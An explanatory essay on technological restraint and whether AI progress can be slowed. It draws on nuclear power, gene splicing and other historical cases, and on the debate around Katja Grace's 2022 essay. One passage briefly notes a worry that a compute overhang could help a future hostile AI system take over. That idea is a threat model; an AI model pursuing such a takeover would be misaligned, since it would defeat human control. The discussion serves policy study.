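# Technologies societies have declined or delayed, and whether they show that AI can be slowed

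## The question and the terms it needs

Technological restraint is an actor's decision to delay, limit or give up a technology it could have pursued. The actor may be a government, a company or a community of scientists. Researchers who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm are interested in past cases of restraint because they bear on whether anyone could slow AI down on purpose.

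Many people doubt that AI can be slowed. They argue that if a technology is feasible and valuable, somebody will build it, so whoever holds back loses the benefits and prevents nothing. Their opponents answer that societies turn down valuable technologies fairly often. Both sides appeal to history, and they can do so partly because they mean different things by "inevitable" and disagree about what counts as declining a technology.

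### The claim that technology is inevitable

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated the inevitability view precisely as a conditional, which he called the technological completion conjecture. As long as people do not more or less stop doing science and developing technology, they will sooner or later gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them.

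Bostrom claims less here than people tend to think. He sets no date. He accepts that funding choices can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and holds only that the neglected ones arrive eventually, either by an indirect route or because general advances in instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He also notes that people may not use a capability once they have it. He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop some technology that they could have developed, even though science continues, as would happen under permanent worldwide restraint.

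A delay of fifty years would therefore not contradict the conjecture. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes it as the idea that if something is doable, somebody will eventually do it. One of his examples is Charles Babbage's programmable mechanical calculator, which fits the conjecture even though Babbage conceived it in the 1820s and engineers had built most of it only by 1991, about 170 years later.

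The claim that matters for AI policy is stronger and much nearer in time. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that AI agents able to replace human workers entirely "will inevitably be created", because they will be far more useful than tools that merely assist people. They see only one real choice, which is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so the argument also supports their business. A rebuttal from the Cosmos Institute calls the belief "more akin to faith than law" and argues that people have steered technology before.

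Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion from history in his book *The Coming Wave*. As Harrison (2023) summarizes the case in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, imperial China refused British manufactures, and all of them had to give way. Some of this history is shaky. Sandberg, for example, finds little evidence that the Ottomans ever banned printing comprehensively. Harrison mainly replies that strategically valuable technologies may well spread in the long run, but that the theory doesn't specify how long that is. A year, a decade and three centuries would all fit it, and the difference between them is most of what matters to anyone who wants time to make AI safe.

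### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made the opposite case long before the current AI boom. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because their products might copy themselves and because small groups might one day build them without large facilities or rare materials. He rejected two ways out, moving humanity into space and building defensive shields against each technology. That left relinquishment, which meant choosing "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

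Joy cited as a precedent the United States' decision to stop developing biological weapons, which it made unilaterally and without preconditions, reasoning that others could easily copy such weapons once they existed. He did not think the example would carry over easily. He wrote that verification, which means checking that the parties to a limit keep it, gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear technology had divided fairly well into civilian and military uses, and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. The technologies he feared had large commercial markets and no such dividing line.

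The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, disagreed. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and asked for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In *Communications of the ACM*, he did accept relinquishment "at the right level" as part of a responsible answer to the dangers, but maintained that giving up technological advance altogether would be economic suicide and that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was also untenable. The two men therefore differed over how much a society can give up, and much of the present argument over AI is over the same question.

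### Forms of restraint

A society can hold back a technology in several ways, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. After a delay, the technology goes ahead. In the 1970s, the first scientists to splice genes from different organisms organized a moratorium, a halt that is temporary or lasts until stated conditions are met, and then resumed their work under guidelines. A partial restriction lets the technology continue within limits, as with genetically modified crops in the European Union. In an abandonment, the actor stops for good. Sweden was able to make nuclear weapons by the late 1950s and formally gave up its program in 1968. Some restrictions are later reversed, as when Canada legalized margarine in 1949 after banning it in 1886, largely at the urging of the dairy industry.

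The reversals are evidence against both sides. Margarine was kept off the market for sixty-three years, a long time for a cheap and simple food, but the delay eventually ended.

### What slowing AI could mean

The companies under discussion build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running enormous amounts of data through specialized chips while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. "Compute" is the usual word for the chips and computing time used to train and run a model. It matters here because chips, unlike ideas, which anyone can copy, are physical goods that a government can count, tax or stop at a border.

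Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote the essay that set off much of the recent discussion. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts three things as slowing AI:

- lowering the general speed of progress, as would happen if funding declined;
- moving people and money away from work that leads more directly to dangerous systems and into other work;
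- halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe, which for some systems might mean forever.

These are quite different undertakings. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, commented on Grace's essay that some of her examples did not look to him like slowing AI. The objection is reasonable, and it affects which historical cases are relevant. A case in which scientists agreed to postpone a few experiments supports the third item on the list but has little to do with the first.

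In 2026 another word, pacing, came into use for limiting how fast the most capable models improve without stopping all training. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing in an essay of November 30, 2026, where he also wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes the line in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and disagrees. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. This is a weaker claim than saying a slowdown is impossible, since governments did conclude those treaties.

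### Two collections of cases

Two research efforts have tried to replace anecdotes with lists of cases. The narrower one is AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if some actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harms that would not fall directly on that actor. The last condition excludes ordinary prudence, such as a company dropping a product for fear of its own losses. The project aims to learn when ethical concerns or risks to other people outweigh a large, concrete incentive, which is rarer.

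Under this method, researchers gather candidate cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. They then pick a promising one and work through a fixed set of questions about it, including how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that have gone through this process.

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value at stake | Possible starting dates |
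|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet, here with reflective particles in the stratosphere) | Global organizations, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974, 2006 |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964, 1987, 2011 |
| Vaccine challenge trials (researchers deliberately infect volunteers) | Drug companies, ethics review boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | 1974 |

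These are order-of-magnitude figures, and AI Impacts does not stick to them. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the annual cost of obstructing nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars in some instances. Beyond the three cases, the group lists plausible ones it has not investigated, including fracking, airships, human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. A separate list covers actors who passed up an apparent gain for reasons other than concern about harm to others. It includes the slow start of nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War and the "AI winters", periods when funding for AI dried up.

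Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, surveys a much wider range of cases. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), on the Verfassungsblog, defines restraint strictly, as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology or at least on deploying it, but his survey also includes delays, whatever their cause. Maas has put the number of candidates at about 160 and says that many need much more analysis. For example, the physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that they started or considered. Soviet officials stopped an early version of the internet. In England, investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

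Other entries on the list may have more ordinary explanations. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to drivers coming to see the combustion engine as more masculine and better suited to touring, but weak batteries would explain much of that decline. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to establish. He also thinks the list may still be too short, because plans that nobody carried out seldom leave good records.

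### Six tests for a case

The number of candidates, whether 160 or three, settles little until it is clear what each case can show. Six questions are mostly enough to sort the cases.

1. Was the technology feasible? Giving up something that would not have worked costs nothing. A 1977 treaty prohibits military weather modification, but cloud seeding during the Vietnam War had been unreliable, and Sandberg notes that militarily useful weather control remains unrealized. The opposite mistake happens too. When a state drops a project because of its risks, Maas's essay warns, later observers may assume that the project was never viable.

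2. Was it valuable to the actor who held back? The term for this is value capture: how much of a technology's benefit goes to whoever decides whether to build it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) sets the trillions that geoengineering might be worth to the world against a net gain of around $10 billion a year for a single large country. The temptation before any actual government was thus a hundredth of the headline figure, or a thousandth. AI Impacts regards this uncertainty as the biggest reason to doubt that its three cases show strong resistance to temptation, and expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

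3. Did anyone hold back on purpose? Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, and, as Grace points out, nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, while infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year. The episode counts against the idea that economic forces sweep every useful invention along. It is no evidence that people can slow a technology when they decide to.

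4. How widely did the restraint hold? In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private funders carried on, some states stepped in with money of their own to keep the research from moving overseas, and the field continued in the United States and elsewhere. Such movement of an activity to places or actors beyond a restriction's reach is leakage, and it is the skeptics' main prediction about AI.

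5. For how long? The answer can depend on where one starts counting, as the dates in the table suggest. AI Impacts could date restraint on nuclear power from the cancellation of a Californian plant in 1964, from Italy's referendum in 1987 or from Germany's decision in 2011 to close its reactors.

6. What would have happened otherwise? By Harrison's account, a small nuclear arsenal offered Sweden little deterrence, and the governing Social Democrats thought it too expensive beside the welfare state, so the program might have ended without any public opposition. Harrison measures the influence of protest as the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. For Sweden, after a few hours' research on each case, Harrison guesses at somewhere between 1 and 15 percentage points.

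## The 2022 argument for considering a slowdown

Grace published the essay on December 22, 2022, for readers who already thought that advanced AI might kill everyone. In her experience, most of them ruled out trying to slow it. They urged one another not to speed AI up, and some had plans to coordinate on caution later, when AI was close to being dangerous, but they usually answered suggestions to slow it now with "of course not". Their main plan was to solve alignment, the technical problem of getting a powerful AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, before anyone built a dangerous one. In Grace's half-joking account, they worked on this for a decade and a half, gave up, and still thought it deluded to try to stop other people from building dangerous AI.

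Some of the reluctance was social. That August, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, the blogger Scott Alexander had compared the ties between AI safety advocates and AI companies to a world in which Greenpeace and Exxon went to the same parties. Shane Legg, an early proponent of AI safety, co-founded DeepMind. OpenAI presented itself as a safeguard against dangerous AI, and some of its safety researchers then left to found Anthropic. Grace suspected that people also disliked looking like Luddites, hoped to live long enough to enjoy what AI would bring, or thought of sabotage and terrorism as soon as they heard "slow down AI". She also noticed people dismissing partial measures, treating a temporary delay as no delay and a rule that would miss one dangerous project as worthless. She admitted that she was seeing only part of a large community.

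### The argument in steps

Reduced to premises, Grace's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If AI has a serious chance of causing human extinction, delaying it is an obvious response, and people should examine it unless they have good reason to rule it out beforehand.
2. "Nobody can hold back a valuable technology" is not a good reason, because societies have often slowed such technologies over safety or ethics.
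3. Economic pressure is not a good reason either, because it often fails to bring even a very useful technology into being quickly.
4. Slowing AI would not take a world government or a treaty that everybody signs, since norms, stigma and shared information also coordinate people.
5. It would not take well-informed regulators, since clumsy rules slow things too.
6. Even a year or two of delay could be worth having.
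7. The remaining difficulties are not clearly greater than those of technical alignment, which the same people consider worth attempting.
8. So people who fear extinction from AI should not dismiss slowing it without serious thought.

Grace says she has no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI, though her tentative guess is yes. In an interview the following year, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she was still asking whether slowing AI was good and what form it should take, since delaying the start of training runs differs from delaying the release of finished models.

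The claim that someone should slow AI needs more premises. A particular measure would have to delay dangerous work more than safety work, without giving the lead to somebody more reckless, and the gain would have to exceed what was lost by waiting. Grace argues for some of these premises but leaves much open. She lists several reasons why fast progress might be safer. For example, if the technology advances smoothly, it is harder for one group to get far ahead of the others, and safety research may go better when researchers have more advanced systems to study. She thinks these considerations could go either way and knows of no decisive analysis.

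The sixth premise, that a delay would be useful, matters more than the historical ones, although history has had most of the attention. Slowing AI might be possible even if no society had ever slowed a valuable technology, but that wouldn't matter if a delay were useless.

### The objections from Alexander and Byrnes

Alexander worried that a campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt the ones that could feel shame, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked whether his readers would prefer that OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He had made up the dates, and he acknowledged that a thirty-year gap might change the answer. American regulation would not bind China, and a deal with China sounded "really hard" to him. But when he said this to people in AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than technical alignment, and he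 conceded the point. He also worried about losing the companies as allies, because they paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research, which creates jobs and cures diseases. He also thought the attempt would do harm by leading AI researchers to see safety people as enemies.

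Grace replies to Byrnes that governments do hold back things that create jobs and cure diseases, and her first example is medical research. Alexander had said much the same, naming genetically modified crops in the EU and nuclear power in the United States as industries that regulation had effectively stopped. He and Grace differed little on whether a slowdown was feasible. In March 2023 he complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268* that people were citing him as an authority against a slowdown. He wrote that he did not oppose slowing AI and had only been explaining the state of the discussion.

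Grace responds to the concern about the alliance by pointing out that many AI researchers are also worried about AI. The median respondent in a survey of machine learning researchers gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction, so asking for caution hardly betrays them. The companies might retaliate, but she regards that as a risk to weigh, not a reason to call caution disloyal. Most people in the world also don't belong to the AI safety community and have no such friendship to lose. Her response answers the moral complaint better than it answers Alexander's practical concern that the companies would withdraw money and access, which she accepts they might do.

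She offers some simple models of the race with China in which going faster is not always the best move. She also points out that if the US would slow down were it not for China, then China is well placed to propose that both slow down. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes Alexander's later argument that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training and would not make America lose the race. But rules that cheap would hardly slow AI, so the argument does little to support a slowdown.

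### How much of the list rests on research

Grace lists ten kinds of technology that she would "guess" have substantial economic value and have advanced or spread drastically slower than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. She was indeed guessing, since AI Impacts had finished its first case studies by April 2023, some months after the essay, and they cover only a small part of the list.

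| On the list | What Grace gives for it | AI Impacts by late 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research | A US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, 1970s to 2000s; deaths during the COVID-19 vaccine trials | Case study of one part, challenge trials |
| Nuclear energy | Name only | Case study |
| Geoengineering | Name only | Case study |
| Fracking | Name only | Plausible, no study |
| Modified foods, gene drives, gene splicing | The gene-splicing moratorium and later guidelines | Modified foods plausible, no study |
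| Cloning and genetic alteration of humans | Little pursued in any country; prison for a scientist in China | Genetic engineering plausible, no study |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Her own doubt whether they are useful | Plausible, no study |
| Recreational drugs | Name only | Plausible, no study |
| Research on human subjects | The paperwork for one of her own surveys | Plausible, no study |
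| Fields with a poor reputation | A general suspicion | Not listed |

Even the entries with details should be read carefully. Strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, but how many of them a vaccine would have saved depends on whether the forbidden trials would have produced one that worked, and Grace gives no evidence on that.

Still, one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that societies never turn down a valuable technology, and the list has several candidates. Grace makes the stronger claim that deliberate slowing is "commonplace". The list cannot establish that, because it includes only technologies that people did slow and leaves out the attempts that failed.

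Grace reprinted most of the list in a later post, *We can prevent progress*, and added the drug industry, which she thinks people overlook because they are so used to its pace. One commenter agreed that people can stop some technologies but argued that AI combines three difficulties. First, it has caused no disaster that would convince an outsider, and scientists have reached no consensus on the danger. Second, stopping it would have massive economic costs. Third, many countries would have to act together quickly. According to this commenter, none of Grace's examples has all three. Nuclear power, for instance, had meltdowns that anyone could understand. Another commenter answered that forgoing future gains is easier than damaging the existing economy, that nobody was proposing to take away today's models, and that a consensus can still form. These are fair points that make the difficulties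 look smaller, but none is an example of a technology that was stopped despite all three.

### Weak economic pressure

Grace's evidence for the third premise is penicillin. She points to the eleven-year gap after Fleming's observation, and adds that people had noticed for thousands of years that molds and plants could stop infections, but had done so little with this knowledge that the effect still counted as a discovery in the 1920s. In a note, she cites a private conversation with her colleague Rick Korzekwa, who may have drawn on a published article and an unpublished draft.

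Even if the history is right, it is unclear why the mold's benefit went unused. The chemistry may have been hard, or nobody may have realized how valuable the mold was. In neither case would an obstacle have overcome a strong economic incentive. Investors in AI do see how much the technology could be worth. AI Impacts noted that by early 2023, annual funding for AI was around $100 billion and Microsoft had just put $10 billion into OpenAI.

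### Coordination without a treaty

Grace thinks coordination includes more than what people tend to picture, which is a global agreement that every party is tempted to break. She gives everyday examples of coordination that nobody had to negotiate. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost everybody knows it would be bad for them, and even people who find Victorian dress prettier rarely wear it in the street, because it would be odd. Norms about acceptable speech can also spread from a small core of believers if people expect to be punished for failing to punish others.

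If AI is so dangerous that building it is bad even for the builder, she thinks the closest parallel is people's avoidance of eating sand. Good information would then be most of what is needed to stop people from building it. But people disagree about the danger, and the disagreement is hard to resolve. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, pointed out that developers rarely choose whether to build the fatal system. They choose whether to build one slightly better than the last, which usually turns out well, and nobody knows where the fatal threshold lies. If ninety-nine companies think the next step is too risky and one does not, that one can still take it and endanger others, whereas someone who eats sand harms only himself.

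Agreement about the danger might not be enough to slow AI either. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies of the danger would produce a decent slowdown, though she says she has little evidence for this. Alexander quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that AI will most likely end the world, but that people will build great companies before it does. This is some evidence against Grace's guess, since Altman leads an AI company despite having said it.

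Her fallback is stigma and local regulation, which could develop separately in many countries. The best example on her list is human genetic modification, which countries with very different cultures avoid without any explicit agreement. AI Impacts found less convergence in its own cases. Social norms were generally local, and nuclear plants, for example, were far more acceptable in France than in Italy. Scientific communities had more influence across borders, and a taboo among climate scientists held back geoengineering research. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo would work as well on AI, because a great many people have already invested their careers in it.

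All of this also depends on whether the public can be persuaded to worry about AI. Grace reports easy conversations about AI risk with drivers, a makeup artist and her therapist. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had similar impressions from drivers and social media, but called these a terrible sample. A reader on another forum said that friends and family thought the idea was crazy.

### Clumsy rules and crude fears

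Grace does not think regulators need to understand AI to slow it, because people who lack the knowledge to make something run well can still make it run worse with almost any interference. People who know nothing about genetic engineering have seriously impeded it by disliking it. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight raised the cost of building nuclear plants in the United States tenfold, which lends her view some support. Jeffrey Heninger, who did the group's case studies, adds in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation can prevent an innovation much more easily than it can stop one from spreading once it exists. That favors acting on the most advanced systems early, before there is anything to copy.

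But a crude rule may push work in an unhelpful direction. One LessWrong commenter tentatively guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring advanced AI slightly sooner, by shifting effort from larger models to better algorithms. Another commenter noticed a tension in the essay. Grace answers the charge of Luddism by saying that people should choose good technologies over bad ones, but that choice requires the same discernment that she says obstruction doesn't need.

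Habryka's main reservation is about the crude fears behind much of the opposition to AI. He had hesitated over a draft of the essay, but in a later review he called most of its arguments good and ranked it among the most important posts of 2022. Around the time it came out, he recalled, he and many others began to pursue slowing AI as a goal. The arguments that gained ground, however, were mostly about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional romance. He thought that anyone who accepted them would have to oppose a large share of all technology, which he considers the central driving force of human success. He still judged that an alliance with people who hold such views was probably right, but he found it hard to join one without absorbing their beliefs. He fears that Grace's method might damage clear thinking even if it works, and he was unsure how far anyone could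 slow AI without doing that damage.

### What a year or two would buy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about extinction risk from AI, expected very little from delay. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace argues that even a year could be valuable, because safety research and policy work would continue. Relations between countries change fairly often, so a deal that is impossible now might become possible. Public opinion can also change very fast, as it did when COVID-19 was spreading in February 2020, and people who had changed their minds might support a longer delay. She also doubts that a slowdown would last only a year or two, since regulation and public distaste have often held technologies back for much longer.

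She remarks that a year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, of which only a tiny fraction has to go to something useful. That is true, but some of the same people would spend the year improving chips and algorithms. The
value of the delay depends on whether safety work would advance faster than the danger grows, and we can't determine that by counting person-years.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that people should try to slow AI. He argued that slowing it builds up an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and better algorithms that would make it easier for a later hostile system to take over. He also thought the burden would fall on the wrong companies. If an alarmed public demanded limits on compute, the limits might bind companies that openly pursue human-level AI and employ safety teams, but miss those that dismiss the risk and say they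 are only building powerful tools. Finally, he thought his own effort was better spent on alignment, though he acknowledged that this reason was specific to him. Shah explicitly set feasibility aside, so his objections count against the claim that people should slow AI but leave open whether they could.

The worry that a slowdown would restrain the wrong companies is strong against public shaming or voluntary restraint, but weaker against a rule that applies to every large user of chips, whatever it says it is building. The overhang is harder to avoid through the design of a policy, and it suggests that the timing of a delay matters as much as its length. Some of Grace's readers therefore preferred to prepare now for a slowdown later, when the extra time would be most useful.

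### Two standards of ambition

Grace says that perhaps her strongest view is that people should not judge slowing AI by a harsher standard than technical safety work. In her account, researchers put enormous effort into alignment even when it looks enormously difficult, but drop the idea of slowing AI when it looks difficult. If Yudkowsky had treated alignment that way in 2005, she writes, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

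This argument is hard to fault on consistency, and Alexander had already granted the comparison in the case of China. There are still reasons to treat alignment research and a slowdown differently. A handful of researchers can begin work on alignment without asking anyone's permission, and if they fail they have mostly lost time. A slowdown needs at least the compliance of people who want to go faster, and a failed campaign could leave them hostile. One commenter on the essay argued that if doubling the speed of safety research takes fewer resources than halving the speed of AI progress, people with limited resources should always do the former. Nobody in the exchange had worked out what resources either would take.

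## Civilian nuclear power since the 1960s

Grace's list includes nuclear energy without details, but engineers and economists have debated its history for decades, which leaves plenty of evidence for checking her guess. A nuclear plant splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam drives a turbine. It emits almost no carbon dioxide or air pollution while it runs. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, as Heninger notes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*.

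Some countries held back nuclear power far more deliberately than others. Italy and Germany shut working reactors for openly political reasons. The United States never banned nuclear power, and people still dispute whether regulators, protesters or ordinary economics stopped its growth there.

### How the expansion stalled

The American movement against nuclear power is about as old as the industry. In 1964 a utility dropped its plan for a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, after local protests. AI Impacts traces national organizations such as Friends of the Earth and the Union of Concerned Scientists to the growth of such protests.

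Construction costs began to climb around 1970, and orders dwindled soon afterward. The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman date the last American order to 1978 in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* and note that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators issued no construction permits for decades after 1979.

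The explosion and fire at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, spread fallout over much of Europe in 1986. Using data from many countries, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, find that the growth of nuclear plants worldwide fell immediately and stayed lower, mostly in democracies. In a 1987 referendum in Italy, the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each of three technical questions. By 1990 Italy had closed all four of its plants. A government elected in 2008 began planning new ones, but in 2011, a few months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

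Germany took longer to decide. Opposition to a plant at Wyhl in the 1970s grew into a national movement and helped create the Green Party. Builders started no new reactors after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, which took office in 1998, banned new construction and negotiated a gradual exit. Angela Merkel's government then extended the life of the newest reactors into the 2030s. In March 2011 a tsunami caused the meltdowns at Fukushima, and some 250,000 Germans protested in the following weeks. By May Merkel had returned to a version of the old plan, with 2022 as the final year. The Russian invasion of Ukraine delayed the end slightly, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. Fukushima worked as a warning shot, an event that turns opinion against a technology, even though the Japanese government has attributed only one death to its radiation.

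### How a protest becomes a lasting cost

In the United States, the national organizations that grew out of local protests never defeated nuclear power outright, even after Three Mile Island, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975, kept tightening its safety rules. Heninger is unsure why. Activists may have intended to slow the industry this way, or the commission may have had no reason to care whether anyone built plants. Korzekwa, also writing for AI Impacts, points out that regulators get blamed when something they approved goes wrong, get little credit when it goes well, and aren't held to account for refusing something good.

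Stricter rules do the most damage when they take effect during construction, because the builder may have to tear out concrete, redesign that part of the plant and wait for another inspection. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) describes a series of design changes that the commission ordered mid-project in the 1970s and 1980s. Makarin and colleagues argue that regulators in general can't credibly promise to leave requirements alone, because citizens can protest after the regulator approves a plant and before the builder finishes it.

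Delay adds to the cost of borrowing. A half-built plant earns nothing while interest accumulates, and at 10% a year a debt doubles in a little over seven years. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same reactor types routinely took 150 to 200. Interest rates also peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which made unfinished reactors even more expensive to finance.

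With many technologies, cost falls by a roughly constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time the total amount ever built doubles. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated learning rates for nuclear power in seven countries with 58% of all the power reactors ever built. Costs had been falling rapidly, but in the late 1960s and the 1970s they began to rise rapidly and construction stalled. Korzekwa takes this as evidence that blocking the use of a technology also blocks its improvement. With fewer plants and fewer small experiments, engineers had less chance to learn how to build cheaply and safely, so nuclear power stayed expensive and utilities ordered even fewer plants.

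Heninger adds that countries building reactors today still use types developed before 1970. Two of China's reactors that seem new descend from an American experiment that ran from 1965 to 1969 and a German plant that opened in 1967.

Loss of learning cannot have started the rise, however, because costs were rising while the industry was still getting plenty of practice. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and estimated a learning rate of minus 115%, meaning that each doubling of the total built multiplied the cost by about 2.15. Costs also rose within each of the four most-used standard designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

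Learning loss more plausibly explains why costs stayed high afterward, once there were fewer experienced crews and suppliers. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that labor on recent plants was up to thirteen times less productive than the industry had expected. When a Georgia utility built two reactors at its Vogtle site, the estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020, with further increases expected.

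### Regulation or economics

The main rival explanation is that nuclear power lost commercially and would have done so without any restraint. Koomey and Hultman make a good case for it. About 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, and the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 cut that to about 3%. Utilities normally aim to have 15–20% more capacity than their peak demand, but by 1975 the margin was 35%, and it stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984, so they had little use for more plants of any kind. Construction of many reactors had begun with as little as 10% of the design complete. A 1978 law then opened electricity generation to independent companies, so investors increasingly bore the risk of cost overruns, which utilities had been able to pass on to their customers.

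Koomey and Hultman conclude that these factors together mattered more than Three Mile Island. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out regulation as a cause, because the rules had been tightening for years before the accident. The explanations also overlap, since a rule change is much more expensive for a builder who is still designing the plant while building it.

Slow growth in demand explains the cancellations of the 1970s better than it explains the decades that followed. American electricity use kept growing until 2008, and companies built other kinds of power plants to supply it. Cheap natural gas came too late to have caused the original stall, though it has hurt the industry since. *Physics Today* lists low gas prices and limited growth in demand among the reasons the US government expected more reactor retirements in 2021. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had closed two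 years earlier, with fifteen years left on its license.

The share of the cost increase that came from safety rules is harder to determine. Eash-Gates and colleagues broke the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect expenses, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. A 1988 government database attributed the rise in these expenses to a growing number of safety rules, the industry's reaction to them, constant redesign, rework, inflexible quality checks and low morale. Most of these are connected to regulation in some way, but nobody has divided the 72% among them. The researchers also found that the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules accounted for only part of this. AI Impacts' statement that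 oversight raised American construction costs tenfold is therefore too strong, since it attributes roughly the whole increase to oversight.

Researchers also dispute how general the increase was. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that earlier studies had covered only 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010, nearly all of them American or French, and gathered the costs of 349 reactors. Nordhaus, who runs a pro-nuclear research group, concluded in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that costs had escalated dramatically only in the United States, after Three Mile Island. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, answered that Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus had ignored known problems with the French data and relied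 on "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. The second criticism matters here because interest is one of the main ways in which delay makes a plant more expensive.

### France and China

France responded to the 1973 oil crisis by deciding to make most of its electricity from nuclear power. The government announced the plan without a public or parliamentary debate. Protests followed but achieved much less than elsewhere, and by the early 2020s nuclear plants supplied about 70% of French electricity. Yet French construction costs at least doubled, according to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), which attributes the increase to France's abandoning a proven American design for a national one and building larger, more complicated reactors.

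So costs can rise substantially, as they did in France, under a government that wants nuclear power and has had no comparable accident. Liu and colleagues estimate that American costs rose about tenfold over the same period, from the 1960s to the 2000s. The difference between the two countries suggests that most of the American rise had causes that were weaker or absent in France. Hostile or unstable regulation is a likely cause, but the United States also had many utilities ordering different plants, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

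Construction costs in China had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Liu and colleagues credit stable rules, cheap state finance, reliable demand and, above all, a long effort to make reactor parts domestically, some of which cost half as much as imports. A Chinese reactor usually takes five or six years to build, about half the time needed in France or the United States. However, Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independently checked cost figures from China are largely missing, and Liu and colleagues warn against comparing cost levels directly between countries.

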